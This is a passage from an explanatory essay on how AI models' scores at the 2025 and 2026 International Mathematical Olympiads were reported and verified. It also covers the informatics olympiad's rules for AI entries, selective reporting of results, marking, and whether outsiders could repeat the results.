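The last of Tao's changes, the silent withdrawal, affects what the public can conclude about AI models in general. Suppose ten companies try the problems, each with a 20% chance of a gold-level score, and only the successful ones announce their results. On average, two will succeed. The public will then hear of two attempts, both with gold-level scores, although the true success rate was 20%.

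*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* pointed out that the IMO publishes students' marks even when they are zero. No public list shows which companies tried the 2025 problems, so outsiders cannot calculate the success rate.

The same bias can arise inside a company that tries several models, or runs one model several times, and reports the best result. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind said how many complete runs it had made. OpenAI would have had no obligation to disclose a weaker result, such as three solved problems, and its staff did not regard success as certain. Brown recalled that about two months before the contest, a colleague would have bet against a gold-level score at two-to-one odds, which implies that the colleague put the chance below one third.

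Some companies disclosed their weaker results. ByteDance announced a silver-level score, and OpenAI said its model had failed on Problem 6. Luong and Lockhart do not say what DeepMind's model wrote for that problem. They write in a closing note that the IMO had confirmed the submitted answers as complete and correct, so DeepMind may have submitted nothing for Problem 6.

Selective reporting makes the two announcements weaker evidence of how reliably such models solve olympiad problems, though a score from a single contest was already weak evidence of that. It does not affect the evidence that a particular proof is correct. DeepMind's five proofs would be just as correct if a hundred other models had failed in secret.

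### Access and repetition

Outsiders could have answered many of these questions by running the models themselves. But on the day of the announcement, Wei described OpenAI's model as experimental and wrote that the company did not plan to release anything with its level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, which OpenAI released soon afterwards, was a different model.

DeepMind promised more access to its model. Luong and Lockhart wrote that "a version of" the model would go to trusted testers, including mathematicians, and then to subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive plan. This access lets people test how well a model does mathematics, but doesn't necessarily let them repeat the contest result. A version for subscribers may use far less computing power on each question, and testers would also need the hints and the collection of solutions.

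DeepMind's own researchers did test the contest model again, on the hard proof problems that their experts marked and on a set of short-answer olympiad problems. They reported that it answered 80.0% of the short-answer problems correctly, as judged by an automatic grader. These results make it less likely that the July result was luck, but they are not an independent repetition, because the company again ran the model and arranged the marking.

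MathArena used other models, as did Huang and Yang, so their tests do not repeat either company's result. An exact repetition would now be weaker evidence than in July 2025, because the solutions have been public for over a year and newer versions of the models could have trained on them. A better test would use new problems under conditions fixed in advance.

The table compares the entries and tests from July 2025. "Not stated" means that the people responsible did not give the information in the accounts discussed here.

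| Entry | Marker | Scheme | Selection of attempts | Time limit | Proofs public? | Could outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three former medallists it hired | Not published | Parallel work, method not stated | 4.5 hours per paper, by its own account | Yes | Not when announced |
| DeepMind | IMO coordinators, by its own account | "Same criteria" as for students | Solutions combined, number not stated | 4.5 hours, by its own account | Yes | Only with the promised access |
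| ByteDance | Software, with a total it says the IMO confirmed | Not stated | Software kept what it could verify | Up to three days per problem | Yes | Proof check, yes |
| Harmonic | Software | None needed for full proofs | Software kept what it could verify | Not stated | Yes | Proof check, yes |
| MathArena | Two experts per proof | Its own | Model chose from 32 | Not stated | Yes | Yes, with public models |
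| Huang and Yang | No outside marker named | Not stated | Model's own repeated checks | Not stated | Yes | Yes, with public models and code |

The two companies with the most widely reported scores disclosed the least about how to obtain them again.

### The informatics olympiad in 2025

The organisers of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, faced the same problem a week after the IMO ended. A server tests the contestants' programs automatically, so the organisers did not have to work out how to mark prose and could concentrate on the conditions under which answers were produced. The IOI published the minutes of its committee's meetings, held in Sucre, Bolivia, from 23 July to 3 August (IOI, 2025).

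The committee's president, Sun Teck Tan, told its members that some AI companies had received invitations as part of sponsorship discussions, without the committee's involvement. One company would compete on site and two remotely, starting an hour after the students. Nobody had signed an agreement, and only the on-site entry had a protocol. Benjamin Burton, a former president of the IOI, described the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning and asked for agreement on when the companies could publish.

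Within days the committee had a set of rules for all three companies:

- Staff would check the on-site entry, including that it had no internet access. The remote entries would rely on an honour system.
- The on-site company could say that staff had verified the absence of meaningful human interaction. The remote companies had to say that nobody had supervised or verified theirs.
- Both kinds of entry would follow the students' limits on time and submissions.
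- The IOI had to approve every announcement, and none could appear until a week after the start of the closing ceremony, at 19:30 Bolivian time on 9 August.
- Announcements could not mention other AI companies.
- The committee asked every company to describe all human interaction in as much detail as possible, to help it design future rules.

These rules address two of the problems at the IMO. A single release time removes the advantage of announcing first, and the required wording makes companies tell readers which conditions nobody checked.

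The rules also set no limit on computing power or parallel copies. They control when and how a company may publish a result but don't require it to publish one, so a company that did badly could say nothing. The IOI was also taking money from companies whose claims it would have to approve. Its treasurer called the amounts substantial, but the sponsorship agreements kept the exact figures private. Members of the general assembly, which represents the participating countries, complained about the lack of transparency, and the committee planned an apology.

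The delegates nevertheless wanted to continue. In a straw poll, 32 supported the idea of an AI competition and 1 opposed it, with strong pressure to restrict it to on-site entries. The scientific committee later made the same recommendation because it wanted to rule out uncontrolled human intervention and leaks of the tasks, which an honour system could not do.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) instead created a separate track for models in 2026. IOAI's *AI Model Track* links to official rules and puts all the models on one leaderboard. If that leaderboard includes every entry, a company cannot hide a poor score. An organisation that is not a sponsor may enter one model free and pays €25,000 for each extra one, which at least makes repeated attempts visible and expensive. But the track is fully remote, which the IOI's scientific committee had just advised against.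 Participating organisations may also nominate a representative to the jury, subject to approval.

### AI entries at the 2026 IMO

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai. Soon afterward, the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network known abroad as RedNote, announced perfect scores of 42. Only seven of the 666 students earned that score.

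Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), drawing on statements from the two companies, reports that they received the problems after the students had finished and that they submitted their solutions for separate evaluation. Xiaohongshu said that the competition's committee had organised the marking and that the rules banned all human intervention, including hints, changes to the answers and choosing between several solutions. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that the deadline was strict and that every participating company followed the same procedure.

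If this account is accurate, the IMO adopted much of what its critics wanted. In 2025, the coordinator who wrote about the closing party found no agreed parameters for AI entries, and *IMO 2025* called for an outside arbiter to set them publicly. The reported ban on human selection is the condition Myers proposed. Official marking would also remove the doubt about OpenAI's panel.

The evidence for all this is weaker than the headlines suggested, because press coverage of the 2026 scores relies on the two companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Xiaohongshu was describing its own result when it said that no language model had previously earned a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process", a statement quoted in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. DeepMind, by contrast, had published a statement from Dolinar. Nvidia, which has no stake in Huawei's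 or Xiaohongshu's success, reported that official IMO graders had given its Nemotron system 30 points. This makes it more likely that an official process for AI entries existed, and the score indicates that the graders did not give every model full marks.

A published rule against human help is better than no rule, but someone has to enforce it. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished, so a deadline limited the time available for an employee to intervene but did not make intervention impossible. The IOI had put staff next to its on-site entry to guard against such help. Neither newspaper's account mentions a comparable check in Shanghai.

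Asharq Al-Awsat also reports that the companies had not published enough to compare the size of their systems, their computing resources or their number of attempts. Even when a rule forbids people to choose between solutions, the system can still write thousands and choose one itself. So Riehl's objection to comparing such a score with a student's applies to the 2026 results as well as the 2025 ones.

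Outsiders may have a better chance of testing Xiaohongshu's model. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that the model, dots-note-3.0, was still in beta and was the lightest of a family of three. The company said it would release the model openly "in the near future" but gave no date. A release would let others measure how often the model solves new problems and how much computing power it needs.

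Other perfect scores in 2026 were much less well verified. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported 42 points for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. According to Jurnalul, Das had organised the test himself, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude had marked the proofs. AI graders have often given too much credit to flawed proofs, and a Claude-based agent marking an Anthropic model is close to marking its own work. Much of the press treated all six scores as equivalent.

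The higher scores make some of the 2025 arguments about marking less important. The gold threshold in 2026 was 29, so a model with 42 points could have lost 13 points and still reached gold level. The claim of a perfect score is as fragile as the 2025 scores of 35 were, since a single deduction on any problem would make it false.

The Standard noted that the two Chinese companies were the first to announce and that others might follow in the coming days, so companies were still releasing their own scores one at a time. The IMO could remove most of the uncertainty about failures by publishing a table of every AI entry's marks on each problem, as it does for the students.
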